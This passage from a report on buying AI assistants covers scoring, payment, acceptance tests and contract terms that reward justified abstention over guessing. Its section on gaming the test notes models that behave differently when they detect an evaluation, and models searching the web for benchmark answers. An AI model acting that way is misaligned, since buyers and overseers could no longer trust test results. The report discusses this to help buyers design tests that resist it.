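$$(k+1) \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \text{threshold}).$$

For B this is 5 × 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 − 0.80), or 0.7225, which matches its 7,225 points. The score is positive only if accuracy on answered questions is above the threshold.

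Some buyers won't be able to estimate both costs. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on systems that classify cases into two groups, notes that the cost-based rule needs every cost, including the cost of declining, whereas a limit on abstentions needs only the costs of mistakes. A contract can avoid using either cost by setting a minimum coverage and a maximum selective risk. It needs both because a system can meet the risk limit by refusing nearly everything and the coverage minimum by guessing. The vendor then has to find the threshold that gives the most answers within the risk limit, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls the central calibration problem.

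The two limits have to be achievable together. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. Ranking the model's answers by the average probability it had assigned to its own words gave an error rate of 36.9% at 80% coverage. Asking the model to check its own answers cut this to 27.1%. At a selective risk of 10%, the same check raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. Neither method could have met a contract demanding 80% coverage at 10% risk, but the check could have met one demanding 45% coverage at that risk. The check helped much less on a set of questions about common misconceptions, so the buyer needs to see how risk changes with coverage on its own questions before it sets the limits.

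Unlike a score, limits also give a vendor that meets both no reason to improve further, and they let a vendor just inside the risk ceiling add some poor answers without penalty. Limits work best as a minimum standard alongside a score or fee that still penalises each mistake.

### When to ask for probabilities

A buyer can also ask for each answer to come with a probability that it is right. This is worth the effort when one system serves several types of question with different thresholds, or when the buyer expects to change the threshold later. During a staff shortage, for example, the office could lower the threshold without asking the vendor for a new version.

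The vendor then needs a reason to report honest probabilities. A proper scoring rule provides one, because the best average score under such a rule comes from stating the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the true probability is $p$ and the system states $q$, the expected score is

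$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=p$. A system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21 by saying 70% and about 0.27 by saying 95%.

The grader should score every candidate answer, including the ones the system withholds, as Terven and colleagues did. Otherwise the vendor could improve its Brier score by withholding answers whose probabilities are likely to score badly. The Brier score also reflects two abilities, stating accurate percentages and telling right answers from wrong ones, so a better score doesn't show which one improved.

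A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy perfectly even when its answers are useless. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence. Ravikumar therefore proposes reporting calibration measures next to accuracy and scoring right, wrong and abstained responses separately.

If the product can't state probabilities, the buyer can run the test several times, announcing a different penalty for wrong answers each time, and see whether the system abstains more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues suggest this kind of audit in their 2025 paper and call the desired behaviour "behavioural calibration". The audit requires more test runs, but it checks the behaviour that caseworkers will experience.

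### Turning the score into pay

To keep the threshold in force after the award, the buyer can build it into the fee. Say the buyer pays $f$ for each answer and $g$ for each justified hand-off. Its staff audit a random share $a$ of the answers, and the vendor pays back an amount $L$, the clawback, for every error they find. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns the vendor, on average,

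$$f - (1-p)\,aL,$$

while a hand-off earns $g$. Answering pays at least as well when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{f-g}{aL}.$$

Take a fee of $1 per answer, $0.40 per hand-off and an audit rate of 5%. For a threshold of 80%, the fraction has to equal 0.2. The difference in fees is $0.60, so $aL$ must be $3 and $L$ must be $60. The clawback is sixty times the fee because the audit misses 19 errors out of 20. Auditing 20% of answers would reduce it to $15, and raising the hand-off fee to $0.70 would reduce it to $30. To match any other pair of costs, the buyer can set

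$$L = \frac{(f-g)(k+1)}{a(1+c)}.$$

If the office paid only the $1 per answer, A would earn $10,000 on the 10,000 questions and B would earn $8,500. Assuming all of B's hand-offs are justified, the hand-off fee and the $60 clawback reduce A's expected income to $7,600 and B's to $8,335, so B earns more than A for the behaviour the office prefers.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The auditors must recognise every error they check and never mark a right answer as wrong. If they recognise only four errors in five, $L$ must rise to $75. The vendor must be unable to predict which answers they will check, and answering must cost it about the same as handing off. The vendor must also care only about average income. A small firm that fears an unlucky month would probably abstain more than the formula suggests. The buyer must also be able to collect the money, and a cap on the vendor's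 liability may prevent that.

The formula also assumes that the system's confidence is accurate. As Terven and colleagues say of their scoring rule, an incentive doesn't ensure that a model estimates its probability of success accurately. If a system reports 80% confidence but is right only 65% of the time, the vendor loses 5 cents on average for each such answer, whereas a hand-off would have earned 40 cents. The vendor therefore has a good reason to find and fix the miscalibration, but caseworkers receive wrong answers until then.

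The office pays only for justified hand-offs because, if it paid for every hand-off, a system that declined all 10,000 questions would earn $4,000. The office can prevent this by also auditing a sample of hand-offs, and a coverage floor limits the damage if those audits are weak.

There is little evidence from practice. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) includes a similar combination of audits and fines in a simulated workplace, but there the employee who supervises the AI system is liable. The researchers mostly told the simulated employee about the liability instead of running audits, so the experiments show responses to a stated penalty but not whether audits would deter a vendor.

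### What contract theory adds

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which arises when one party makes a hidden choice that affects the other. Most research on AI contracts studies the hidden choice of which model produces the answer, rather than whether to abstain. Vendors often charge per token, a word fragment that a model reads or writes. A vendor paid this way can send questions to a cheaper model, and the buyer may not be able to tell.

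Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, study payments based on an automatic quality grade. They look for the cheapest contract that gets the vendor to use its best model when the buyer doesn't know the vendor's exact costs, and they prove that such contracts correspond to optimal statistical tests. In effect, the buyer pays most for grades that the best model would often earn and cheaper models seldom would. On a set of conversations, the best scheme in which pay rises with quality paid nothing for a poor reply, a baseline amount for an acceptable one and more for an exceptional one.

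Their model rules out negative payments. A $60 clawback makes the payment for a single answer negative, though not B's total bill. If the vendor refuses to risk more than the $1 fee on any answer, auditing 5% of answers can't deter guessing. With a hand-off fee of $0.40, even checking every answer raises the threshold to only 40%. To reach 80%, the office would have to check every answer and pay $0.80 per hand-off, which is Kalai and colleagues' abstention credit in the form of a fee.

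A buyer who can impose large clawbacks may instead be tempted to audit very rarely. The formula depends only on the product $aL$, so the office could audit one answer in 10,000 and claim $30,000 per error. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, for rewards that depend on an inspection. A buyer can keep saving money by inspecting more rarely and attaching larger payments, so no best contract exists, and the near-best ones involve very large payments that are almost never made. A best contract does exist if inspections can only reduce the vendor's pay, or if the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate in advance. A clawback meets the first condition, but in their model pay also can't fall below zero, so the buyer still needs a real audit budget.

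They also show how to spend that budget. In a test with 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, the buyer first checked only whether a reply was longer than 250 characters. The best contract paid $0.03 for long replies without further checks. It sent short replies to human graders and paid $0.47 if they preferred the reply to a reference answer. Assuming each preferred reply was worth $2, the buyer was 14% better off than under the best contract without selective checks. Under this contract, "I don't know" would count as a short reply, presumably lose the comparison and earn nothing. A buyer who used this method would have to add a payment for justified abstentions.

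Incentives can also fail when a contract ends early. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, examine buyers who may leave at any time. If a buyer pays per success and leaves after the first one, the vendor receives one payment whichever model it uses. The vendor then does better with the cheap model whenever the better model raises the success rate by a smaller factor than it raises the cost. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.36 times as much. Paying only for an unbroken run of successes fails if the buyer leaves after the first mistake, because the vendor then never gets paid. They prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment ties pay to a running statistical test of whether the results look like those of the promised model or the cheap one. The buyer needs a larger budget when the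 two are hard to tell apart.

The closest result on paying for abstention is in *Double or Nothing* (2014), which studies how to pay online workers who may skip questions they are unsure about. Each right answer on a hidden check question multiplies the worker's pay, a skipped one leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to the minimum. The paper proves that this is the only payment rule that meets the paper's requirements, and extends it to workers who state how confident they are. But for a system that gives thousands of answers, one wrong answer on a check question would cancel all pay above the minimum, much as in the contract that pays only for an unbroken run of successes.

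The prospect of future business can partly replace a clawback. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models vendors who compete repeatedly for the same customers and finds that the threat of losing future income can make costly checking worthwhile. This could justify a smaller $L$, provided the buyer discovers enough errors to act on them.

These models generally assume that the vendor maximises its fees minus its running costs. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends this assumption by arguing that AI providers are typically for-profit companies. The models also require a buyer who can negotiate. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues have in mind organisations with market power, such as a large health-care company. A county benefits office may have to accept a vendor's standard prices, but it can still use $k$ and $c$ to score bids.

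## How can a buyer test abstention before accepting a system?

A buyer that lacks the bargaining power to set the fee can often still make payment depend on an acceptance test. The benefits office's test has to show that the assistant answers when the rulebook has an answer and declines when it doesn't. A vendor's demonstration rarely shows either, because the vendor picks the questions.

### Choosing the questions

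The best starting point is a random sample of questions that caseworkers have asked, taken from help-desk logs or emails to the policy unit. Staff search the rulebook for each answer and label the question answerable or unanswerable. Real questions contain the misspellings, local terms and half-explained situations that invented ones tend to lack. The office can also use the labels to estimate what share of its daily questions the rulebook can't answer.

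Testers can enlarge a small sample artificially. In *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, the testing firm Resaro describes how it tested Singapore Airlines' search assistant with 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were synthetic, and the rest were the airline's own test questions with synonyms and misspellings added. Resaro scored each response against a reference answer. This method works well for accuracy and completeness, but it measures abstention only if the reference answer is sometimes "I don't know", and Resaro doesn't mention any such questions.

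The office therefore has to add canary questions, which the system should decline because the tester knows the answer is not in the material the system may use. The driveway question is a canary, and the office's sample of real questions will probably contain a few more.

It can make others by hiding information from the assistant. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) presents a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency that splits documents into single facts and writes a question from each. The tool discards overlapping questions, then removes one fact at a time and asks the question that depends on it. The office could remove the rule on lodgers and ask about a client who rents out her spare room. It could then restore the rule and ask again, to test whether the assistant answers when it can.

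Recent changes are another source of unanswerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave systems a wiki about the video game Minecraft as it stood on March 31, 2025. The test had 300 questions about things the wiki documented only later and 700 that the earlier pages answer. A county could build a similar test from a rule change that isn't yet in its rulebook.

Canaries have to look like the other questions, or a system could learn to recognise them by their wording and decline them. Thakur and colleagues wrote answerable and unanswerable questions by the same procedure and dropped any containing words such as "new" or "recently". Each question began with a short account of the player's situation, which often led the search engine to familiar but unhelpful pages. When they removed these accounts, all ten models tested abstained more often on the unanswerable questions.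 Caseworkers' questions usually come with a story about a client, so the canaries should too.

Someone also has to confirm that each answer is missing, because a rule can appear under another name in a different chapter. Thakur and colleagues had a second model check every candidate against the earlier pages, then reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and dropped 21 malformed ones.

Missing documents are only one reason to abstain. The office can borrow other question types from AbstentionBench, such as questions that lack a necessary detail. For example, "Is my client over the income limit?" can't be answered without the size of her household. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a set of yes-or-no questions about photographs, uses near-identical pairs so that a tester can trace a changed response to one change in the evidence. The office could similarly ask about the income limit with and without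 the household size. *VB* also labels "abstain" as the correct response only if independent annotators agree that a careful person couldn't answer.

To test contradictory sources, the tester can load two pages that give different income limits, with nothing to show which is current. The contract has to define the right response. Quoting both limits and referring the caseworker to the policy unit is probably more useful than only answering "I don't know". If one page has a later date and later pages prevail under the rulebook, the system should give that page's limit instead of abstaining.

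Finally, the test needs plenty of answerable questions. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) used 51 questions to compare several ways of searching a document. Five of the questions had no answer in the document. Two systems declined all five, but one of them also declined eight of the 46 answerable questions, while the other, a simple text search, declined none. A test made up only of unanswerable questions would have scored the two systems the same.

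### Writing the grading rules

The office should write its grading rules, including rules for hedges and denials, before anybody sees a response. Thakur and colleagues asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, an item that appeared on the wiki after their cut-off date. One model replied that the item wasn't in the game and would therefore give 0 points. They call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no grounds for saying the item didn't exist. An assistant would make the same mistake if it told a caseworker that driveway income is exempt because no rule mentions it.

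Their grading instructions would work well in a contract. A response that says the information is missing but answers anyway counts as an answer. If the response declines and adds background, it counts as an abstention, as long as it doesn't present the background as the answer. An assistant could therefore decline to answer, show the caseworker the rule on lodgers, and still pass.

A correct answer to a canary is harder to score. Both do Rosario and colleagues and *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) count it as a failure. Although a vendor may object that the caseworker got the right answer, the model answered from memory, and how reliable that is depends on the subject. In *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) examined questions for which the search had missed some of the necessary evidence. Models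 still got 35% to 71% of them right on collections of prominent documents, but none right on another collection.

Government rules seem closer to the second case. Foo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 331 questions about Singapore's immigration, pension, health insurance and driving rules. When it answered without the necessary fact, its answers were at least partly right 23% to 33% of the time, depending on the set-up. Newer models may know more, but a lucky answer about one county rule is still weak evidence that a model will get the next one right.

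### Testing the product as the buyer will use it

Test results for the underlying model may not carry over to the finished product. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning and some without. Without a search engine, the models abstained on an average of 17.1% of the unanswerable questions. One search of the wiki raised this to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more rounds of searching lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewriting the search query and re-sorting the results, two common improvements, together lowered abstention in all 12 models tested. A vendor could add any of these features as an upgrade without meaning to affect abstention.

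Instructions also affect how often a system abstains. In tests by Foo and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 40% of questions when told to cite its sources and say if it found nothing relevant, and on 61% when told to rely strictly on the documents.

The office should therefore test the assistant through the caseworkers' own screen, with its own rulebook and the instructions that will apply in daily use. It should also record the model version, settings and hosting company. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI bodies in nine countries and the European Union, warns that the same model can perform quite differently on different hosts.

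### A test of three commercial products

The closest published example of such a test is the August 2026 comparison by do Rosario and colleagues. They took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same documents to products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. They kept 18 questions as canaries because the documents collected for them turned out not to contain the answer. They asked each product every question three times, giving 54 canary trials per product. The last three columns show points per question at different error penalties, with abstentions scoring zero.

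| Product | Accuracy | Accuracy when answering | Declined | Canary trials answered | Score at $k=1$ | Score at $k=4$ | Score at $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 (22.2%) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 (98.1%) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 (16.7%) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The products differ far more on the canary trials than in their accuracy when they answer. Gemini's product answered all but one of the canary trials, which helps explain why it leads on overall accuracy but loses that lead when errors are penalised.

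CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often and answered the fewest canaries, yet it scored lowest at a penalty of 4. It declined 289 times when the documents contained the answer, about 10% of the answerable trials. In 258 of those cases its search returned no sources, so better search might recover many of the lost answers. On these figures it would overtake Gemini's product at a penalty of about 5.6, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 85%.

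The rule for scoring correct canary answers had a large effect on the results. Of the 53 canary answers from Gemini's product, 33 were factually right, but the researchers scored them as wrong. If they had scored correct canary answers as right for every product, OpenAI's lead at a penalty of 4 would have shrunk from 0.07 points to about 0.02, and Gemini's product would have come first at a penalty of 1. A buyer who publishes $k$ in a solicitation should therefore also publish the canary rule.

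The share of canaries matters even more. They made up 1.8% of this test, whereas 20% of the benefits office's 100 test questions had no answer in the rulebook. If the three products behaved the same way with 20% canaries, Gemini's score at a penalty of 4 would fall to about −0.08, while CustomGPT.ai's product would score 0.50 and OpenAI's 0.54. The office can add as many canaries as it needs for a reliable measurement, but it should weight them by their share in the random sample of real questions.

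The researchers' ties to CustomGPT.ai weaken the study, although they released their logs. OpenAI's and Google's products also received an instruction that included wording for declining, while CustomGPT.ai's platform didn't accept instructions with individual requests, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. This makes the CustomGPT.ai product's low violation rate more impressive, but the products' abstention rates aren't strictly comparable. The questions concerned public facts, which a model may remember from training, and the Google product ran a Flash model instead of the larger Pro version.

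The 54 canary trials are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only 18 questions. The published 95% interval for CustomGPT.ai's product runs from 9% to 29% and treats every trial as independent. Counted by question, the product answered 3 of the 18 canaries, and an exact calculation gives an interval of roughly 4% to 41%. OpenAI's product answered 4, which is too close to tell the two apart, but the results do distinguish both from Gemini's.

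### Grading by people and by models

Grading with models is cheap. The whole test campaign by do Rosario and colleagues used about 33,000 votes from model graders and cost less than $900 in API fees. A small model first classified each response as an answer or an abstention. Three larger models from different developers then graded the answers without being told which product each came from, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them.

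But a trial run showed that the first model had been failing silently. The software's fallback would have scored every abstention as a wrong answer. In the final results, at a penalty of 4, this fault would have lowered CustomGPT.ai's score from 0.77 to about 0.32 and put Gemini's product first. The totals might not have looked odd, because a product that abstains often would have appeared to make many mistakes.

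A buyer can catch this kind of fault by first testing the grader on responses with known labels, including plain abstentions, hand-offs, policy refusals and hedges. NAAIMES also advises starting with small runs, keeping the graders' logs and comparing model grades with human ones on a representative sample. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, likewise recommends that human experts check a sample.

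People disagree about these labels too. Thakur and colleagues had three annotators label 70 responses, and their model grader matched the majority on 96%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between pairs of annotators averaged only 0.57, compared with 0.74 between the grader and an individual annotator. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that several ratings of a response can be reasonable, which makes a single "correct" label misleading. If two policy officers can't agree on whether a reply is an abstention, the office should rewrite the rule before the test or state that it will accept either label.

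Graders also need the reference answers. Foo and colleagues asked a Gemini model with web search to judge GPT-4o's answers without the references, and it accepted 59% of the mostly incorrect answers as factual. For the canaries, the office may not need a model grader, because a caseworker can read about a hundred short responses in a day.

### How many canaries are enough?

If a system answers a share $v$ of all possible canaries, the chance that it declines $n$ independent ones in a row is $(1-v)^n$. With $v$ at 5% and 59 canaries, that chance is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. A system that declines all 59 therefore supports the claim that its violation rate is under 5%, at 95% confidence. For any other limit, the number needed is

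$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-v)}.$$

A buyer needs 149 canaries with no violations to support a claim that the violation rate is under 2%, and 299 to support a claim that it is under 1%. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These sizes are sensible for covering a topic, but 30 canaries with no violations support only a claim that the rate is under 10%.

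Requiring zero violations can reject good systems. A system with a true violation rate of 2%, well inside a 5% limit, would fail the 59-canary test about 70% of the time. The office can reduce this risk by using more canaries and allowing a few violations. Every row below supports the same claim, that the true violation rate is under 5%.

| Canaries | Violations allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At a true rate of 2% |
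|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 63% |

The calculation requires independent canaries. Asking the same 20 questions three times shows whether the system behaves consistently, but it doesn't produce 60 independent canaries. Fifty-nine questions about one missing page are hardly more independent. Thakur and colleagues allowed at most two questions per passage and ten per page for this reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a statistical method, in report AI 800-3, for estimating how a model would perform on questions beyond those in a test.

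Buyers need a separate sample of answerable questions to measure over-abstention. If the assistant declines 10 of 200 such questions, its true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Even that range is too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that standard intervals leave out variation from prompt wording and the choice of model grader, which can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. A system that narrowly meets a limit might fail if the prompts were worded slightly differently.

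### How vendors could game the test

A vendor who sees the questions in advance can add the missing pages to the rulebook or instruct the model to decline each canary. NAAIMES therefore recommends keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, although it begins with models that interpret images.

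The office can give the vendor practice questions and still keep the test set sealed. NAAIMES advises testers to adjust a system on one set and report results only on another, and suggests holding back 20% to 30% of the questions. The office should decide the size of the sealed set first, because that set must contain the 59 or more canaries.

Running the test reveals the questions to whoever operates the servers, so a vendor that fails should face new canaries on its next attempt. The contract should also limit the number of attempts. A system with a 5% violation rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-canary test by luck, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Under a stricter rule they set themselves, do Rosario and colleagues fixed the configuration before a single launch and could not repeat a run because of its results.

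A vendor could also raise the confidence threshold for the test and lower it afterwards. The answerable questions limit how high the vendor can set it, because a system that declines too many of them fails. To detect a lowered threshold, the office has to record the settings and test again once the system is in use.

Models may behave differently in a test even if the vendor does nothing wrong. NAAIMES warns that this can happen when something in the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may notice the test without mentioning it. The office can make the test harder to detect by sending the questions from ordinary caseworker accounts over several days, mixed in with real queries.

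Web access creates another loophole, because a system could find a neighbouring county's driveway rule online and present it as the office's own. NAAIMES has seen models search the internet for benchmark answers and recommends disconnecting models from the internet when the task doesn't require it. But if the finished product will search the web, the canaries have to be questions whose answers aren't on the web either.

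Messing adds that developers can exploit measurement noise by optimising for it instead of real performance. A vendor allowed to choose the prompt wording or the model grader could try several and report the most favourable result, so the buyer should choose both in advance.

The vendor needs protection too, because a buyer who has second thoughts could use bad questions to fail a good product. After the test, the office should show the vendor each failed question with the relevant rulebook passages, and let somebody outside the project settle disputes. It can then retire those questions.

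### Official guidance that buyers can cite

IMDA's Starter Kit is the most useful official document for buyers testing abstention. The voluntary kit covers testing before launch and presents the tool by Foo and colleagues as a way to check whether a system can detect when it lacks an answer. The kit's separate tests for irrelevant requests, such as asking a flight-booking assistant for a hotel, measure something closer to policy refusal. IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark.

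NAAIMES is a good source on running and grading a test, but it excludes tests of refusals and of how a model tends to behave. A buyer can cite it in a solicitation for keeping logs or checking a model grader, but not for defining a proper abstention.

NIST has two relevant drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the first, AI 800-2, in January 2026. That draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and NIST specifically invited comments from procurement specialists. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* followed in August 2026 with a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. This suits a buyer with its own rulebook better than a standard benchmark does. Comments closed on October 6. A contract that cites either draft should give its date, since the text may change. A federal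 agency with a contractual right to run its own benchmarks would still have to set its own limits for canary violations and over-abstention.

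## What keeps the behaviour in place after signing, and what can a buyer recover if it lapses?

An acceptance test measures one version of the assistant, and the vendor can change almost every part of it afterwards. The model developer may replace the model. The integrator may edit the standing instructions, add another round of searching or lower the confidence threshold. Even a small edit to the instructions can matter, as the Singapore tests of GPT-4o showed.

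The caseworkers' questions change too. Suppose the state rewrites its income rules and the county is slow to update its rulebook, so that it lacks answers to 40 questions in 100 instead of 20. In the office's test, assistant C declined 5% of the answerable questions and answered 10% of the unanswerable ones. If those rates hold, its coverage falls from 78% to 61% and its selective risk rises from 6.4% to 10.2%. With fixed limits on coverage and selective risk, the vendor would be penalized for the county's outdated rulebook. Separate limits for answerable and unanswerable questions avoid this.

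### Controlling changes

The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the contract names the exact model version and the vendor may not change it without the buyer's consent. The pin should also cover the instructions, the search settings and the threshold.

A pin lasts only as long as the developer keeps the version running. Law Zava cites Anthropic, which told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, giving them 61 days' notice. An integrator can't postpone that date, so Law Zava suggests that the buyer ask to see the developer's notice and the integrator's migration plan.

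The buyer therefore needs advance notice of updates. In the version of its services agreement that GSA approved in April 2026, OpenAI promises notice when an update "materially reduces" functionality. An update that makes the model answer more questions might not trigger that notice, because it could look like an improvement even if many of the new answers are guesses. It is safer for the contract to list the changes that require notice, whether or not the vendor thinks they matter.

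The office also needs a test period when both versions run. GSA's new clause asks federal contractors to make reasonable efforts to provide one. Law Zava advises agreeing on when the period starts and how the buyer will get access to the new model while the old one still works. The buyer should also keep its own test questions and tools, because a vendor's evaluation service can be shut down too. OpenAI scheduled its service to close on the same day in November that Anthropic's model was due to retire.

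Running both versions on the same canaries makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the old version answered 3 of 153 canaries and the new one answered 11, with nine answered only by the new version and one only by the old. The separate 95% intervals for the two results overlap, but if the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time.

The office should retest after any listed change and after a major revision of the rulebook. It should also retest every quarter, in case somebody changed the system without telling the office.

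Some buyers will want to control the abstention threshold themselves. A vendor can reasonably refuse responsibility for mistakes at a setting it didn't choose. The contract can hold the vendor to its service levels at the agreed threshold and let the buyer use other settings at its own risk.

A buyer can't enforce any of this without logs. For each question, the log should record the passages the search found, the versions of the model and instructions, the threshold, the estimated confidence and the response. When the assistant doesn't answer, the log should also record the reason, such as no relevant passage, conflicting passages, a missing detail, low confidence, a policy rule or a technical fault. Where possible, the reason should come from the software step that stopped the answer, because a model asked to explain itself may invent an explanation. Law Zava recommends retrieving a sample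 record during the pilot to see what is missing.

### Drafting the service levels

Three service levels would cover the office's main concerns. The limits are only examples.

| Service level | Numerator | Denominator | Sample, each quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers | Canaries the assistant answered | All canaries sent | 153 new canaries, sent from caseworkers' accounts | 5% |
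| Wrong answers | Answerable questions it answered wrongly | Answerable questions it answered | 400 real questions, which the office draws at random from the logs | 6% |
| Over-abstention | Answerable questions it declined | All answerable questions in the sample | The same 400 questions | 10% |

Policy officers would check the 400 real questions against the rulebook, about six per working day. Policy refusals and technical faults need separate counts, because otherwise a change in the buyer's policy or a broken search engine would show up as over-abstention.

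The contract also has to specify how to treat unclear evidence. With 153 canaries, three violations or fewer support the claim that the true violation rate is under 5%, and 13 or more support the claim that it is over 5%, each at 95% confidence. A count from 4 to 12 supports neither claim. At acceptance, an unclear result should count against the vendor, because the buyer hasn't yet agreed that the product works. But a vendor will probably want proof of a breach before it pays a penalty. If the contract requires at least 13 violations for a penalty, a system with a true rate of 10% would avoid it in about 23% of quarters.

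A reasonable compromise is to run a larger second test after eight or more violations. A system with a true violation rate of 2% would trigger the second test in about 1% of quarters, compared with about 99% for a system with a true rate of 10%.

Hosted software usually comes with an availability target, which can undo these protections. The target should measure how much of the time the service is running. Suppose the integrator instead defines availability as the share of requests completed without human help, and owes a credit whenever it falls below 99%. Assistant C declined 22 of the office's 100 questions, 18 of them correctly, so its availability would be 78% and its vendor would owe the credit every month, while Assistant A would score 100% by guessing.

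The office can fix this by counting any valid response that arrives on time, including "I don't know" and a hand-off. But an assistant whose search engine has crashed could then answer "I don't know" to every question and still count as available. To prevent this, the office can use the logged reasons to count abstentions caused by technical faults as downtime.

### What vendors promise in their standard terms

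A service level needs a remedy, and the vendor's standard terms often limit what the buyer can claim. An express warranty is a specific promise in the contract about the product, and a disclaimer states which promises the vendor is not making. OpenAI's GSA-approved agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* contain far more disclaimer than warranty.

| | OpenAI (GSA-approved version) | Anthropic |
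|---|---|---|
| Performance warranty | Services will materially match their documentation | None |
| Accuracy of outputs | Disclaimed; the customer must evaluate them | Disclaimed; the customer must check them |
| General cap on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Cover for claims by third parties | Mainly intellectual property | Intellectual property |

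OpenAI's cap has exceptions, including gross negligence and fraud. A model that guesses too often would rarely qualify.

Other vendors use similar wording. OpenAI's general business terms still included its accuracy disclaimer in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated archive of company terms. The archive also quotes a twelve-month cap from Cohere, another model developer. Buying a finished application doesn't necessarily give the buyer more protection. IPsoft, which sells AI applications, tells customers that it does not test or verify outputs. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* makes users of its Co-Scientist research tool solely responsible for verifying accuracy.

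If OpenAI's documentation describes when a product declines to answer, a product that guesses instead may breach OpenAI's documentation warranty. But the vendor writes the documentation, so the buyer is better off with a separate promise about abstention in the contract.

The promise also has to be in the right document. Under OpenAI's agreement, the order form overrides the standard terms, but terms in the customer's own purchase order are void. The agreement also replaces earlier communications, so a claim about abstention in a sales presentation may not be binding unless the order form repeats it. Federal News Network's *Winning a government contract may not end scrutiny* (2026) reports that US government bidders may still face scrutiny of their claims after an award. Anthropic can update its terms on 30 days' notice, while other changes need both signatures. A buyer would need a signed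 amendment that Anthropic can't replace with a general update.

For the benefits office, the warranty could read: "At the agreed threshold, the assistant will decline at least 95% of questions that the rulebook does not answer, measured as in the service levels." The vendor can promise this without guaranteeing that every answer is accurate. The order form should state that the general disclaimer doesn't cancel this warranty.

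### Can a clawback fit under the cap?

A clawback can fit well within a cap of twelve months' fees. The earlier vendor answered 10,000 questions at $1 each and got 800 wrong. With a 5% audit and a $60 clawback per error found, it would repay about $2,400, against $10,000 in fees. The clawback would reach the cap only if a third of the vendor's answers were wrong.

The cap can still limit the clawback if errors are discovered early, because it counts only fees already paid. If the office has paid for 100 answers, the cap is $100, and a second discovered error takes the clawback past it. All other claims against the vendor also count towards the cap.

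The integrator may struggle to recover a clawback from its own supplier, the model developer. Suppose it pays the developer two cents per question for 10,000 questions, and the developer's liability is capped at those fees. The integrator can then recover at most $200 of a $2,400 clawback, even if the developer's update caused the errors. It will raise its price to cover that risk or refuse the clause.

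A $60 charge for an error that costs the office $10 on average may also look like a punishment, and courts in many common-law countries won't enforce an agreed sum far above the likely loss. The office can recover the same amount by charging a lower rate for the estimated number of errors in all the answers, not just those found in the audit. If an audit of 500 out of 10,000 answers finds 40 wrong, the best estimate for the full set is 800. Deducting $3 for each of the 800 gives $2,400, the same as charging $60 for each of the 40, and $3 is well below the average loss. The contract should define this deduction as part of the price and state that the liability cap doesn't apply to it.

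### Credits, repeat work, refunds and termination

Many software contracts offer only a service credit for a missed service level, and some make it the sole remedy, meaning that the buyer gives up every other claim for that failure. (The "Service Credits" in OpenAI's May 2025 commercial agreement are something else, namely prepaid balances for buying its services.)

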